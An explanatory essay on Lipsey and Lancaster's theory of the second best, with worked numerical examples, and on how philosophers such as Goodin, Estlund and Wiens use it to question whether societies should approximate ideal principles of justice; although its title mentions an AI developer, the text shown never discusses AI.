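# The second-best objection to approximating political ideals, and what it says about one AI developer restraining alone

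## Political ideals and the theorem of the second best

The theory of the second best comes from welfare economics, the branch of economics concerned with which outcomes are good for a society as a whole. In *The General Theory of Second Best*, Lipsey and Lancaster (1956) proved its central theorem, that when one condition for the best possible outcome is not met, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best course. Political philosophers later took an interest in the theorem because it seems to bear on whether a society that cannot become fully just should come as close to full justice as it can.

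### Ideal theory

In philosophy, "ideal theory" is work on ideal principles, the principles that a fully just society would satisfy. The best-known example is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which argues for giving every citizen the same basic liberties and for the difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only where they benefit the worst off.

Rawls derived his principles of justice on favourable assumptions. The most important is general compliance, meaning that citizens have a "sense of justice" and do their part without taking advantage of others. Wiens (2015), in *Assessing Ideal Theories*, identifies two more, that the society has enough material resources to protect everyone's basic liberties and that it has no dealings across its borders. Such assumptions are background conditions, circumstances that a theorist takes for granted to derive ideal principles.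 No existing society meets all of Rawls's conditions.

Rawls deliberately assumes a closed society and general compliance to isolate the problem of how people who are willing to treat each other fairly should share the benefits and burdens of living together. He never claimed that a closed society is better than an open one. Assuming general compliance also lets a theorist compare rival principles cleanly, by imagining two societies that each fully follow a different set of principles and asking which is more just. If both societies contained cheats, it would be hard to tell whether a bad result came from the principles or from the cheating.

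A common view is that such a theory is useful even in a world with cheats because it gives reform a target. Wiens calls this the Target View, which holds that reform should aim to satisfy ideal principles as far as possible. Many of its defenders add that the target is useful even if nobody ever reaches it, because a society that gets most of the way there is better than one that gets less far. This is the idea of approximation, which means choosing the available option that most resembles the ideal in its descriptive features.

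The idea is natural, but it does not always hold. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, notes that apparent counterexamples are easy to find. Gradoz (2025) gives one in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*. A cook has promised friends a chocolate cake and finds that there is no chocolate in the house. The cook would do better to buy a cake from a bakery than to follow the rest of the recipe, even though buying a cake has almost nothing in common with the original plan.

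A defender of approximation need not worry much about the cake, because leaving out the main ingredient is an abrupt change and political reform is often gradual. But the theorem also covers gradual reform, where small changes in a society make only small changes in its value and getting near the ideal looks safe. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, points out that Lipsey and Lancaster's model assumes continuity, which means that two nearly identical options always have nearly identical value, so their result does not depend on a sudden drop in value.

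### One monopoly among competitive markets

The economists' ideal was Pareto efficiency. An allocation of goods is Pareto efficient if no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. One condition for efficiency is that, for every pair of goods, the rate at which consumers would willingly swap a little of one for a little of the other (the marginal rate of substitution) equals the rate at which the economy can shift production from one to the other (the marginal rate of transformation). If the two rates differed, producers could leave everybody better off by shifting output toward the good that consumers value more than the amount of the other good given up to make it.

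Perfect competition satisfies all these equalities at once, because each price settles at marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Real markets are seldom perfectly competitive, but it does not follow that governments should bring each sector as close to the competitive ideal as they can, whatever happens in the others.

In the 2015 paper Wiens imagines an economy with three goods. A pound of apples costs $3 to produce at the margin and sells for $3, and a pound of bananas costs $1 and sells for $1. A monopolist restricts the supply of coconuts, which cost $1.50 each to produce and sell for $3. At these prices shoppers are willing to swap one coconut for one pound of apples, but the resources used to produce a pound of apples could produce two coconuts. Moving some production from apples to coconuts would therefore make people better off (Wiens's text reverses the direction, evidently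 by a slip), but the monopolist prevents this. Efficiency fails for every pair of goods that includes coconuts, but it still holds for apples and bananas, because shoppers will swap three pounds of bananas for one of apples and production can replace one with the other at the same rate.

Keeping apples and bananas efficient may not be the government's best policy while the monopolist controls coconuts. The efficient price for bananas was worked out for a market in which coconuts were also priced efficiently, and the monopolist has since driven shoppers away from coconuts and toward the other fruit. Suppose that people who give up coconuts mostly eat bananas instead. A tax on bananas might then send some of them back to coconuts, and this gain could outweigh the harm of distorting the choice between apples and bananas. Whether it does depends on people's tastes.

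### The theorem and its proof

Lipsey and Lancaster generalized the point. They considered n quantities, x₁ to xₙ, each of which can vary by small steps. A function F gives the total value of any combination, and a constraint, G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0, determines which combinations are possible. In economics, F usually stands for social welfare and G for the limits of production. The mathematics doesn't require this interpretation, and Lipsey and Lancaster noted in passing that their theory concerns maximization problems of every kind. That remark is the main justification for applying the theorem to political philosophy.

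Write Fᵢ for the marginal value of xᵢ, meaning the gain in F from a small increase in xᵢ while everything else stays fixed. Write Gᵢ for its marginal cost in terms of the constraint. At the best possible point, marginal value is proportional to marginal cost for every variable:

Fᵢ = λGᵢ

The number λ, a Lagrange multiplier, is the same in every equation. The reason is simple. If one variable yielded more value per unit of cost than another, a small shift of resources toward it would raise the total, and the point would not be the best after all. Dividing each equation by the one for xₙ eliminates λ and leaves n − 1 equations:

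Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ

Each of these optimum conditions specifies how two variables must balance at the first best, the best outcome under the original constraint. In economics, they require consumers' and producers' rates to be equal.

Now suppose that the condition for x₁ fails and will go on failing. Lipsey and Lancaster represent the obstacle as a further constraint:

F₁/Fₙ = k·G₁/Gₙ, with k different from 1

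In the fruit economy, with coconuts as good 1 and apples as good n, k is 2 because a coconut trades for a pound of apples but costs half as much to produce. Critics objected that no real monopolist keeps price at a fixed multiple of cost. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, agreed but said that k was only an illustration. It stands for any obstacle that nobody is going to remove.

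The best outcome that satisfies both constraints is the second best. Despite the name, it need not rank second among all outcomes, and Wiens observes that it might rank forty-seventh. A given ideal has no single second best, because each combination of obstacles has its own. An obstacle can count even if it is removable, such as a tax that a government could repeal but won't.

The added constraint brings a multiplier of its own, μ, and the equations for the best point become:

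Fᵢ = λGᵢ + μHᵢ

Here λ generally takes a new value. Hᵢ is the effect of a small increase in xᵢ on the blocked relation, that is, on F₁/Fₙ − k·G₁/Gₙ. The extra term is the heart of the proof. Before, a planner choosing xᵢ had to weigh only its value against its cost. Now the planner must also consider whether a little more of xᵢ makes the distortion more or less burdensome, as a banana tax might by sending shoppers back to coconuts. Dividing by the equation for xₙ as before gives:

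Fᵢ/Fₙ = (λGᵢ + μHᵢ) / (λGₙ + μHₙ)

This agrees with the old condition, Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ, only if μ is zero or Hᵢ/Gᵢ equals Hₙ/Gₙ. The obstacle rules out the first case, because if μ were zero, the equation for x₁ would also return to its old form. In the second case, xᵢ and xₙ would disturb the blocked relation to exactly the same degree relative to their costs, and nothing guarantees that they do. The H terms depend on interaction, which is how the marginal value or cost of one thing changes as the quantity of another changes. Lipsey and Lancaster stressed that economic theory seldom settles even whether these terms are positive or negative, and gives no hint of their size.

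Lipsey later acknowledged that Vilfredo Pareto and Paul Samuelson had both seen that when some optimum conditions fail, meeting others cannot be presumed to help. James Meade had worked through many particular cases in *Trade and Welfare* (1955), the book from which the phrase "second best" came. Lipsey and Lancaster stated the result in general form and proved it. According to a recollection that Gradoz quotes, Lancaster produced the proof in an afternoon. The printed algebra contained several slips, which later reprints corrected, but they did not affect the theorem.

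### A worked example

A small example illustrates the theorem. Let total value be the product of three quantities, x·y·z, and let the three add up to 3. They could represent three things a society cares about, each worthless without the others, that compete for a fixed budget. More of any one is an improvement if the other two stay the same, so none of them is harmful in itself.

The marginal values of x, y and z are yz, xz and xy, and all three marginal costs are 1. The condition that pairs x with z is therefore yz/xy = 1, or x = z. Similarly, the condition that pairs y with z gives y = z. With a total of 3, the first best is (1, 1, 1), which has a value of 1.

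Now suppose an obstacle forces z to be twice x, which is the added constraint with k = 2. The other condition, y = z, is still attainable. Meeting it gives x + 2x + 2x = 3, so x is 0.6 and y and z are both 1.2. The value is 0.6 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 0.864.

We can find the true second best by substituting 2x for z, which makes the value 2x²y and the budget 3x + y = 3. Since y = 3 − 3x, the value is 6x² − 6x³, which peaks where 12x − 18x² = 0, at x = 2/3. Then y is 1, z is 4/3, and the value is 8/9, or about 0.889.

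| Outcome | x | y | z | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First best | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Obstacle in place, y = z kept | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.864 |
| Second best | 0.667 | 1 | 1.333 | 0.889 |

Keeping the condition that can still be met, that y equals z, makes things worse. The obstacle requires two units of z for every unit of x, so z is large for a reason unrelated to the value of y. Setting y equal to z therefore makes y too large and leaves too little of the budget for x, the scarcest of the three. Cutting y from 1.2 to 1 frees 0.2 of the budget for x and z together, and the product rises.

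At the second best, the amount of y is 1, just as in the ideal, but its ratio to z has changed, since y is now only three quarters of z. Keeping y at its ideal level would therefore have led to the second best, while keeping it at its ideal ratio to z would not. The exact match in level is specific to this value function, under which y always gets a third of the budget, but the difference between levels and ratios is general, and Wiens's later reading of the theorem depends on it.

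This example simplifies one from Lipsey and Lancaster, in which a private monopoly produces x, a competitive industry produces z, and a nationalized industry produces y. The question is what the nationalized industry should charge. The ideal rule is to set price in line with marginal cost. With the numbers used here, the monopolist's price relative to z is twice its relative cost, and the best relative price for the nationalized industry is 4/3 of its relative cost. The nationalized industry should therefore also charge more than marginal cost, but with a smaller markup than the monopolist's.

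The obstacle causes most of the loss, the fall from 1 to 0.889, and no policy can undo it. Insisting on y = z loses a further 0.025, less than 3 percent of what was attainable. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that meeting the remaining conditions is not in general best, but they did not prove that it is bad. The loss from doing so could be trivial or severe, depending on the case.

Getting close to an ideal can mean keeping the amounts near their ideal levels or meeting as many of the optimum conditions as possible. In straight-line distance, the second best is slightly nearer to the ideal point (1, 1, 1), at 0.47, than the outcome that keeps y = z, at 0.49. The nearest permitted point is roughly (0.64, 1.07, 1.29), and its value is 0.886, almost as high as that of the second best. So a planner who keeps the amounts as near as possible to their ideal levels does very well here, and better than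 one who meets as many optimum conditions as possible. Lipsey and Lancaster's proof is about conditions and applies to distance only indirectly. Distance also depends on the units used to measure the goods.

### What separability rescues

Suppose there is a fourth good, w. Value is now w·x·y·z and the total is 4, so the first best has one unit of each. The obstacle is still z = 2x. Setting both y and w equal to z, as the ideal conditions require, gives a value of about 0.853. The second best is x = 2/3, z = 4/3 and y = w = 1, with a value of 0.889.

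Here y and w have both lost their ideal balance with z but kept their ideal balance with each other. The rate at which a little y can replace a little w without loss is w/y, which does not depend on x or z, and the obstacle involves only x and z. So it is still best to split whatever budget x and z leave over equally between y and w. In the notation of the proof, H is zero for both y and w, so the correction terms vanish from the equation that compares them.

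The property behind this is separability, which limits interaction between variables so that a planner can set some of them well without regard to the others. If w could instead partly substitute for x, a shortage of x would make w more valuable relative to y. The right balance between y and w would then shift, even though the obstacle affects neither directly.

Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston raised the point against the theorem in 1965, and later economists worked out exactly which forms of separability make the old conditions hold. Lipsey accepted that if two parts of an economy do not affect each other, a distortion in one gives no reason to adjust the other. The 1956 paper was meant to exclude such cases by assuming a general equilibrium, in which everything depends on everything else. But Lipsey denied that the exception mattered much in practice, and knew of few, if any, empirical demonstrations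 of separability. The welfare economist Yew-Kwang Ng, whom Wiens cites, likewise thinks it would be surprising to find separability in an economy with thousands of products.

That judgment is about economies, where goods compete for the same wages and workers, and it does not automatically carry over to political ideals. The theorem does not establish whether liberty, equality and security are as interconnected as the prices of fruit.

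### How much Lipsey and Lancaster proved

The 1956 paper contains a milder and a stronger verbal statement of the theorem. The milder one is that when one optimum condition fails, the others are "in general" no longer desirable. The stronger one is that a society reaches the second best "only by departing from all other optimum conditions." Writers on the subject have often repeated the stronger wording.

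The stronger statement goes too far, because in the case of the fourth good the second best departs from some of the remaining conditions but respects another. Wiens notes that economists have long known this, and proposes the more careful claim that meeting all the other conditions does not necessarily achieve the second best. In the milder statement, "in general" has its mathematical sense, meaning that the result holds unless the functions F and G have some special structure. The statement concerns what one may infer without knowing that structure.

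Another weakness of the stronger wording is that the number of conditions a society departs from depends on how one lists them. In the four-good example, one can state the ideal as x = z, y = z and w = z. If x = z is blocked, the second best violates both of the other conditions, which fits the stronger wording. But one can also state the same ideal as x = z, y = z and y = w, and then the same second-best outcome violates y = z but satisfies y = w. Neither the advice to satisfy as many of the ideal conditions as possible nor the claim that the second best abandons all of them has a fixed meaning until someone settles on a list.

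So when one part of an ideal is out of reach, the theorem removes a reason for keeping the rest, but it doesn't show that the rest must be abandoned. Whether to keep the rest depends on how the parts interact.

### No general rule for partial improvements

The theorem is about the best attainable outcome, but reformers usually want to know whether some step would improve on the status quo. For that question, Lipsey and Lancaster drew a further consequence, which Wiens calls the negative corollary. When some optimum conditions hold and others fail, we can't tell in advance which of two situations is better by counting the conditions that hold in each. Meeting more of the conditions may raise welfare, lower it or leave it unchanged.

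In the three-good example, satisfying the additional condition y = z can help or harm, depending on the starting point. With the obstacle z = 2x still in place, moving to y = z from x = 1/3, y = 2 and z = 2/3 nearly doubles the value, from 0.444 to 0.864. The same reform lowers the value if it starts from the second best, from 0.889 to 0.864.

Lipsey and Lancaster went further and wrote that a situation which meets more of the conditions is not even *probably* better. Their proof does not establish this, because it contains no probabilities. A claim about what is likely would need some account of which situations reformers tend to face. In the three-good example, where x can range from 0 to 1, moving to y = z does harm only if x already lies between 0.6 and about 0.73, and does good otherwise. One toy example doesn't establish anything about real economies or societies, but it does show that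 a change can improve matters from most starting points even when improvement isn't guaranteed.

The corollary also applies to some proposals that sound fair or tidy. Lipsey and Lancaster saw no reason to believe that equal monopoly power across industries is better than unequal monopoly power when every industry has some. Income tax also distorts choices. It seemed to do so less than taxes on particular goods because it leaves the relative prices of goods alone, but no government can tax leisure, so an income tax makes leisure cheaper relative to everything people buy with their wages. A few years before Lipsey and Lancaster wrote, W. J. Corlett and D. C. Hague had shown that uneven taxes on goods can do better, with the highest rates on things people use in their free time.

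Lipsey and Lancaster examined a simplified economy with a single monopolized good and constant costs. They supposed that a planner knows, for the relevant pairs of goods, whether more of one makes the other more or less valuable at the margin, but not by how much. In only one of the eight possible combinations could the planner tell whether the price of some third good should be above or below its marginal cost. In the other seven, the planner would need to know more to do better than guess. More than half a century later, Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, still defended the same lesson, that the effect of any one policy change on welfare varies with its context.

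A tariff example from the 1956 paper, which Lipsey retold in 2007, shows how the best policy depends on context. A small country produces one good, X, and imports two others, Y and Z. It has a tariff on Z that it will not remove, so its people consume too much X and too little Z. Under the ideal, free trade, there would be no tariff on Y either, but with the tariff on Z in place, zero is not the best tariff on Y in any of the following three cases. If people use Y together with X, the best tariff on Y is higher than the one on Z, because it discourages the overconsumption of X. If Y is a substitute for both of the other goods, the best tariff lies between zero and the tariff on Z. If people use Y together with Z, the country should subsidize Y, since making Y cheaper leads people to buy more Z.

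## The case against getting as close as possible

Political philosophers first applied the theorem to examples much simpler than its mathematics. In *Political Ideals and Political Practice* (1995), Robert Goodin imagined a buyer whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce, which the dealer doesn't have. The buyer might well prefer a one-year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, even though the Ford has two of the three ideal features and the Mercedes has none.

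Goodin thought societies face the same sort of choice. Ideally a society would have liberty, equality, fraternity and material prosperity together, but the first three might be possible only where people are very poor. His example was the Eritrean People's Liberation Front, a guerrilla movement whose fighters travelled without a change of clothes because sympathizers in the next village would swap clean clothes for their dirty ones. Roy Pateman, who described the practice, remarked that villagers would be happy with it only as long as nobody had many clothes.

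If fraternity depends on scarcity in this way, a society that grows rich loses some of it. If the goal is to keep as many of the ideals as possible, approximating them means staying poor, because the poor society has three of the four. Many people would rather have a moderate amount of each. The argument holds whether the ideals conflict by their nature or only because of how the world happens to be, as long as nobody can remove the conflict soon.

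Goodin also noted that the usual methods for weighing several goals score each goal separately and add up the scores. Progress on one goal then counts the same however badly the others are going, so it always helps unless it sets back another goal. This is no longer true when the goals interact. For instance, a right to sell land may protect poor families where the courts are honest but cause them to lose their farms where the courts are corrupt.

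Goodin objected to political prescriptions that ignore circumstances, but he did not challenge the underlying values. Wiens sets out how defenders of ideal theory can therefore reply. They can say that values conflict even in favourable conditions, and that one purpose of principles of justice is to determine how to balance them. Reformers can then aim for that balance without trying to maximise every value.

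### Institutions and compliance

A year later Bruce Coram applied the theorem to institutional design in a book chapter. Suppose reformers want to copy an institution that works well under certain conditions, but in a place that lacks one of those conditions. Coram thought it unclear whether they should stay as close to the original as possible or build something completely different.

He warned against the "fallacy of continuity", the assumption that similar starting conditions give similar results, and the "fallacy of stretchability", the assumption that small changes to an institution have small effects. One of his examples was a well-known paradox of majority voting. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third A, C, B. Option A beats each of the others by two votes to one. If the third voter swaps A and C, A still beats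 B and B still beats C, but C now beats A, so this small change leaves no option that beats both of the others.

*What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, by Hammerton and Patra, gives a more everyday case. A government adds $1,000 to the retirement fund of anyone who pays in at least $1,000. A saver who can spare only $900, and pays it in because it is close to the recommended amount, gets nothing from the government.

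Such jumps are a danger for anyone who copies institutions. But Wiens objects that small changes can have large effects in ideal conditions too, so Coram's two fallacies are not specific to the second best. The fallacies also fall outside Lipsey and Lancaster's model, which assumes that value never jumps. And a defender of ideal theory can aim to satisfy the ideal's principles with whatever institutions do so best in the circumstances, rather than copy the ideal's institutions.

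That reply takes the principles themselves for granted. Brennan and Pettit, in *The Feasibility Issue* (2005), question it by looking at compliance. Ideal theorists usually assume general compliance, while economists are more likely to ask whether a scheme is incentive-compatible, meaning that people with ordinary motives would have reason to go along with it. Brennan and Pettit suggested that philosophers could develop the same perspective.

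If two people each earn $50,000, a 30 percent income tax takes $15,000 from each. But if one is self-employed and hides $20,000, that person pays only $9,000. The government could recover the missing $6,000 by raising the rate to 37.5 percent, but the honest taxpayer would then pay $18,750 and the other $11,250. This keeps the ideal's rule that everyone pays the same share of reported income, but defeats its purpose of taking the same amount from people who earn the same. A tax on spending might do better because it would reach the hidden money when its owner spent it, even if a fully honest society wouldn't need one.

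### Red wine, white wine and a mixture

One could object to the car example that closeness shouldn't be measured by counting features. Amartya Sen's example in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) doesn't depend on counting. Someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either of them to a mixture, although the mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is. Only the share of red varies, so there is no dispute about which glass is closer to the ideal. Yet as that share increases from zero, the wine gets worse for this person before it gets better.

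Some social arrangements work the same way. If the ideal is for everyone in a country to drive on the right, as its neighbours do, then everyone driving on the left is second best, and half the drivers using each side is a disaster. Sen's larger aim was to show that people can compare the options in front of them without first describing a perfectly just society. The wine example supports this by suggesting that even an ideal people agree on may be little help in ranking the other options.

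### When a background condition fails

Goodin makes the most ambitious version of the argument in *The Bioethics of Second Best* (2012), a chapter on medical ethics. His earlier article was about ideals that cannot all be realized together. In the chapter, the problem arises whenever any condition that an ideal theory presupposes is missing.

Goodin lists five things that may be in short supply. A country may lack the material means to produce enough vaccine in time, or the knowledge to make it. It may have no institution for matching donated organs to the most suitable patients. Its people may lack the motivation to do what is right, as when parents give the last dose to their own child instead of a stranger at greater risk. Or everyone may be willing and able to help but fail to coordinate, so patients get the right treatments in the wrong order. If even one of these things is lacking,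 Goodin warns, the prescriptions of ideal theory might need changing "right across the board."

This version of the objection rules out the earlier replies, because falling back on ideal principles does not help once the conditions behind them fail. No actual society meets all those conditions, so the warning applies to every society. Wiens doubts that the theorem supports so broad a warning, but defenders of the Target View will find this version the hardest to evade.

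Goodin gives two reasons why the option closest to the ideal may not be the best one available. He calls the first suboptimization, which means doing as well as possible on some of the things that matter while ignoring the rest. The car buyer who insists on new and silver makes this mistake. If newness and colour are worth one point each and luxury is worth ten, the Ford scores two, while a Mercedes with most of the luxury of a Rolls-Royce might score seven. The features don't interact here, so simple addition gives the right answer, and the buyer's only error is to treat them as equally important.

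The second reason is that the areas affect one another. Education helps people look after their health and find work, and good health helps them keep their jobs. No fixed set of points for each area can capture these effects.

Goodin borrows another example from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who says the Catholic Church regards the life of a nun as the ideal for women but accepts that most women cannot make the sacrifice. The Church's second best is motherhood, not life as a nun who is lax about chastity. Someone who follows the ideal only partly can betray what was valuable about it, while a quite different life has a value of its own.

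Goodin argues that making the world more like the one ideal theory assumes is sure to avoid the problem only if reformers supply every missing condition. If they supply four out of five, the ideal's prescriptions may fit no better than before. Giving up on ideals and building theories around existing circumstances is not a complete solution either, because circumstances may change faster than theorists can revise their work.

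Another approach is to divide a problem into parts and deal with each separately, but this works only if the parts don't affect each other, and they often do. For example, spending on public housing can keep people out of hospital, but a housing department that looks only at its own budget has no reason to count the hospitals' savings.

When policies are hard to reverse, Goodin recommends that governments prefer ones that will still work if circumstances change. Suppose a disease threatens several communities, few people travel between them, and there isn't enough vaccine for everyone. Vaccinating the travellers could protect every community, which is close to the ideal of protecting everyone. But if new transport links suddenly brought many more travellers, the plan would fail, and nobody could take back the vaccine already used. It might be better to protect some communities thoroughly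 and leave others exposed, although this looks less like the ideal from the start.

### Estlund's pills

David Estlund criticizes approximation but defends ideal theory. In *Utopophobia* (2020), he argues that a theory of justice can be correct, and worth having, even if no society will ever live up to it. *A Little Bit Utopian?*, a 2013 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, quotes an earlier remark of his that justice may be something people ought not to try to produce or "even to approximate" in realistic conditions. Estlund thinks the failure of approximation is compatible with ideal theory because understanding what justice is and deciding what to do are separate tasks.

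Estlund calls the mistaken assumption Superset. According to this principle, if a set of conditions is valuable when all of them hold, then adding one more of them to those already met is always an improvement. He defines the fallacy of approximation as inferring from the value of the complete set that larger parts of it are better than the smaller parts they contain.

In his main counterexample, a doctor prescribes three pills. Taking all three is best, but taking two may be worse than taking none. Hammerton and Patra adapt this to two pills, one that controls a dangerous heart condition and another that relieves the first pill's debilitating side effects. If only one is available, taking it may not be a good idea. They contrast this with an ointment for a sprained ankle and drops for dry eyes. A patient who can't get one of these should certainly use the other, because each works on its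 own.

Estlund calls the dangerous kind of interaction strong negative synergy. It occurs only when the combination does so much harm that adding a part of the ideal makes things worse overall. One part being less useful without another is not enough. If one of two medicines works half as well by itself, taking it is still better than taking nothing.

Superset treats each condition as either met or unmet. This limitation matters for politics because liberty, equality and security come in degrees. Hammerton and Patra point out that the saver with $900 commits the fallacy of approximation but does not obviously add a new condition to a set, so Estlund's definition does not cover the case.

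Estlund also describes what he calls a countervailing deviation, a second departure from an ideal that offsets the harm of the first. A society where everybody always acted justly would not need criminal courts or compensation for victims of crime. Once some people commit crimes, abolishing the courts would make the society more like the ideal in one respect but less just overall, because the courts help offset the harm of those crimes.

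The nationalized industry's markup and the second tariff in Lipsey and Lancaster's examples are also countervailing deviations. A reformer who removed differences from the ideal one at a time would remove the ones that were helping by offsetting other deviations.

### Whether the point needs a theorem

Estlund reasonably rests his argument on the pills example rather than on Lipsey and Lancaster's proof. Superset is a claim about every valuable set of conditions, so a single counterexample refutes it, and anyone can understand the pills without calculus. A counterexample also works where the theorem doesn't apply. Hammerton and Patra note that the theorem requires quantities that vary smoothly, and that the colour of a car is not such a quantity.

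Wiens replies that such examples work because the danger of half measures in them is so obvious. They show that approximation sometimes fails, but a reformer could accept this and still trust approximation wherever it looks safe. Intuition cannot identify the cases that look safe but aren't, but Wiens thinks the mathematics can.

He illustrates this with a case that Estlund suggested to him. A doctor prescribes one ounce a day of each of two liquid medicines, which strengthen each other. The patient asks whether it would be harmful to take less of one than of the other. The doctor says not to worry, because more of either is always better than less, up to one ounce. It seems obvious that a patient who can't take the full doses should get as close to them as possible. According to Wiens, the theorem implies that in cases with this structure, this reasoning can fail under certain conditions.

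A failure is easy to construct with numbers. Suppose the benefit is the product of the two doses in ounces, so that the full prescription gives a benefit of 1. More of either medicine is always better as long as the patient takes some of the other. The pharmacy has only two packs left. One contains a full ounce of the first medicine and 0.2 ounces of the second, for a benefit of 0.2. The other contains 0.55 ounces of each, for a benefit of about 0.3. The first pack gets one dose exactly right and contains more medicine in total, 1.2 ounces against 1.1, but is the worse choice.

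Neither pack is poisonous, and no small change in dose causes a sudden drop in benefit. The first pack is worse because an ounce of one medicine does little good with so little of the other. But the second pack is closer to the prescription in straight-line distance (0.64 against 0.8), so a patient who measured closeness that way would choose correctly. The doctor's reassurance is true, but it doesn't settle which measure to use.

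Estlund and Wiens are therefore answering different opponents. Estlund's pill example is enough to answer someone who thinks that approximation always works. Most sensible reformers, however, admit exceptions but expect to recognize them, and answering them requires Wiens's mathematics.

### The objection in premises

The shared argument can be put as follows.

1. An ideal has several parts, and a society often cannot realize all of them.
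2. The value of realizing one part can depend on how far the society realizes the others.
3. So when one part is missing, an option that keeps more of the remaining parts, or keeps them more fully, can be worse than an option that resembles the ideal less.
4. Reformers should choose the best option available to them.
5. Therefore, the fact that an option is closest to the ideal does not establish that reformers should choose it.

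In the 2012 version, premise 1 also covers societies that lack one of the background conditions. Some of the examples support step 3 without premise 2. The car example, for instance, requires only that some features matter more than others. Either way, the argument is hard to reject because it concludes only that approximation is not guaranteed to be best.

A second conclusion, that approximation is a bad guide, requires the further premise that in politics the closest option is often much worse than some other option that reformers could have identified. If the closest option were the best one nine times in ten, and nearly the best the tenth time, steps 1 to 5 would all be true and approximation would still be an excellent guide.

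Most of what the critics say supports only the first conclusion. Sen says that a drinker "may prefer" either wine to the mixture, and Coram says that the best choice "is not clear." Estlund denies that we can assume approximation is an appropriate goal, or even that it probably is. This goes a little further, since it rules out a presumption in favour of approximation, but he does not claim that approximation is probably inappropriate.

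Brennan and Pettit's concern about compliance is a reason to distrust recommendations that depend on everyone cooperating, but it does not by itself show that options close to the ideal tend to be worse than others. Brennan went further in a 2007 article of his own, writing that when one of three conditions fails, the best feasible option will "in general" violate all three. Hammerton and Patra reply that the theorem shows only that the best feasible option need not satisfy the other two.

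In his 1995 article, Goodin mainly warns against "assuming naively" that more of an ideal is better than less, which is the first conclusion. He adds in the abstract that ideals "may well be imperfect guides" to choices among second-best worlds. This is closer to the second conclusion, although an imperfect guide can still be the best one available. In 2012 he calls the theory of second best "cautionary rather than condemnatory" and allows that the usual method might work fine in some circumstances. Yet he ends by saying that the trouble is "not easily avoided" and calls the theory's cautions "firm," which suggests that he means more than a bare possibility of failure.

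Wiens's 2015 paper has a similar gap. Wiens describes a "stiff anti-approximation warning," but the warning is that an approximate realization of an ideal is not *necessarily* best in the circumstances. Wiens also says that reformers cannot expect steady progress toward an ideal to make a society steadily more just. That would matter a great deal to a reformer who counted on every step to be an improvement, but much less to one who expected occasional setbacks.

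To reach the second conclusion, the critics would need evidence about how the parts of actual political ideals interact. Goodin accepts this, and says that whether the second best resembles the ideal depends on "boring empirical facts." The examples of cars, wine and pills show how approximation can fail, but not how often, so they cannot supply those facts.

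## Wiens's narrower reading of the theorem

Goodin's 2012 warning covers every society, because every society lacks some condition that ideal theorists assume. Wiens argues in the 2015 paper that Lipsey and Lancaster proved a narrower result. Their theorem is that if one optimum condition fails, meeting the others is not necessarily best. To apply it to politics, philosophers have to decide what counts as an optimum condition, and they have given three answers.

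In his 1995 article, Goodin takes the unmet condition to be a basic value, such as liberty or fraternity, that a society cannot realize together with the rest. Coram takes it to be a feature of an institution that reformers want to copy. On the most common reading, which Goodin adopted in 2012, it is a background condition such as general compliance.

The reading in terms of background conditions matters most because it is the only one that stops defenders of the Target View from falling back on the ideal's principles. Wiens thinks this reading is mistaken.

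### Inputs and outputs

The argument depends on a distinction between a model's inputs and its outputs. Economists who study competitive markets assume that there are no monopolies, everyone has full information, transactions cost nothing, and buying and selling has no side effects on other people. These assumptions are the model's inputs, and the equalities economists derive from them between consumers' and producers' rates of exchange are its outputs. Rawls's inputs include general compliance, sufficient resources and closed borders, and his outputs are the principles of justice.

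Lipsey and Lancaster's verbal statement of the theorem uses the phrase "optimum conditions" twice, first for what fails and then for what society should depart from as a result. Goodin takes the first use to refer to inputs and the second to outputs. Wiens thinks it more charitable to give the phrase one meaning throughout.

Suppose it means inputs both times. Applied to Rawls, the theorem is then that if citizens lack a sense of justice, the best society may not have closed borders. That may be true, but it is irrelevant because Rawls never held that closed borders were part of the best society. Now suppose it means outputs both times. Then if a society fails to give its citizens equal basic liberties, the best it can do may not include satisfying the difference principle, which a Rawlsian would want to know.

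The mathematics supports the reading in terms of outputs. Background conditions enter Lipsey and Lancaster's model through the constraint G, which determines what combinations are possible. When they introduce the obstacle, they leave G unchanged and add a new equation, F₁/Fₙ = k·G₁/Gₙ, which contradicts one of the equations derived from F and G. So an output fails, and the proof is the same whatever caused the failure.

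A missing input often causes an output to fail, but either can happen without the other. A regulator could make the coconut monopolist sell as many coconuts as people want at $1.50, the marginal cost. The economy would still have a monopoly, so an input would be missing, but every price would equal marginal cost and all the outputs would hold. Conversely, if a government taxed coconuts in an economy with perfectly competitive markets, an output would fail even though the markets themselves had no defect.

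A referee objected that economists now recognize many sources of distortion, so any gap between assumed and actual circumstances should count as a second-best problem. Wiens replies that these sources all cause the same kind of failure, an unmet output. Economists also have theorems connecting competitive markets to efficiency, but nobody has proved a comparable connection between Rawls's assumptions and his principles. Pointing out that some citizens cheat therefore does not yet show that any principle of justice will go unmet.

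### A gap in the popular argument

With the distinction in place, Wiens reconstructs the usual argument against the Target View:

1. At least one of the circumstances that ideal theorists assume is missing from the actual world.
2. If an assumed circumstance is missing, reformers should not necessarily aim to satisfy any of the ideal principles.
3. Therefore, reformers should not necessarily aim to satisfy any of the ideal principles.

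The argument is valid, and hardly anyone disputes premise 1. But Lipsey and Lancaster did not prove premise 2. Their result, in political terms, is that if one ideal principle remains unmet, reformers should not necessarily aim to satisfy the others. If this replaces premise 2, the argument becomes invalid, because premise 1 is about missing circumstances and doesn't imply that any principle will remain unmet.

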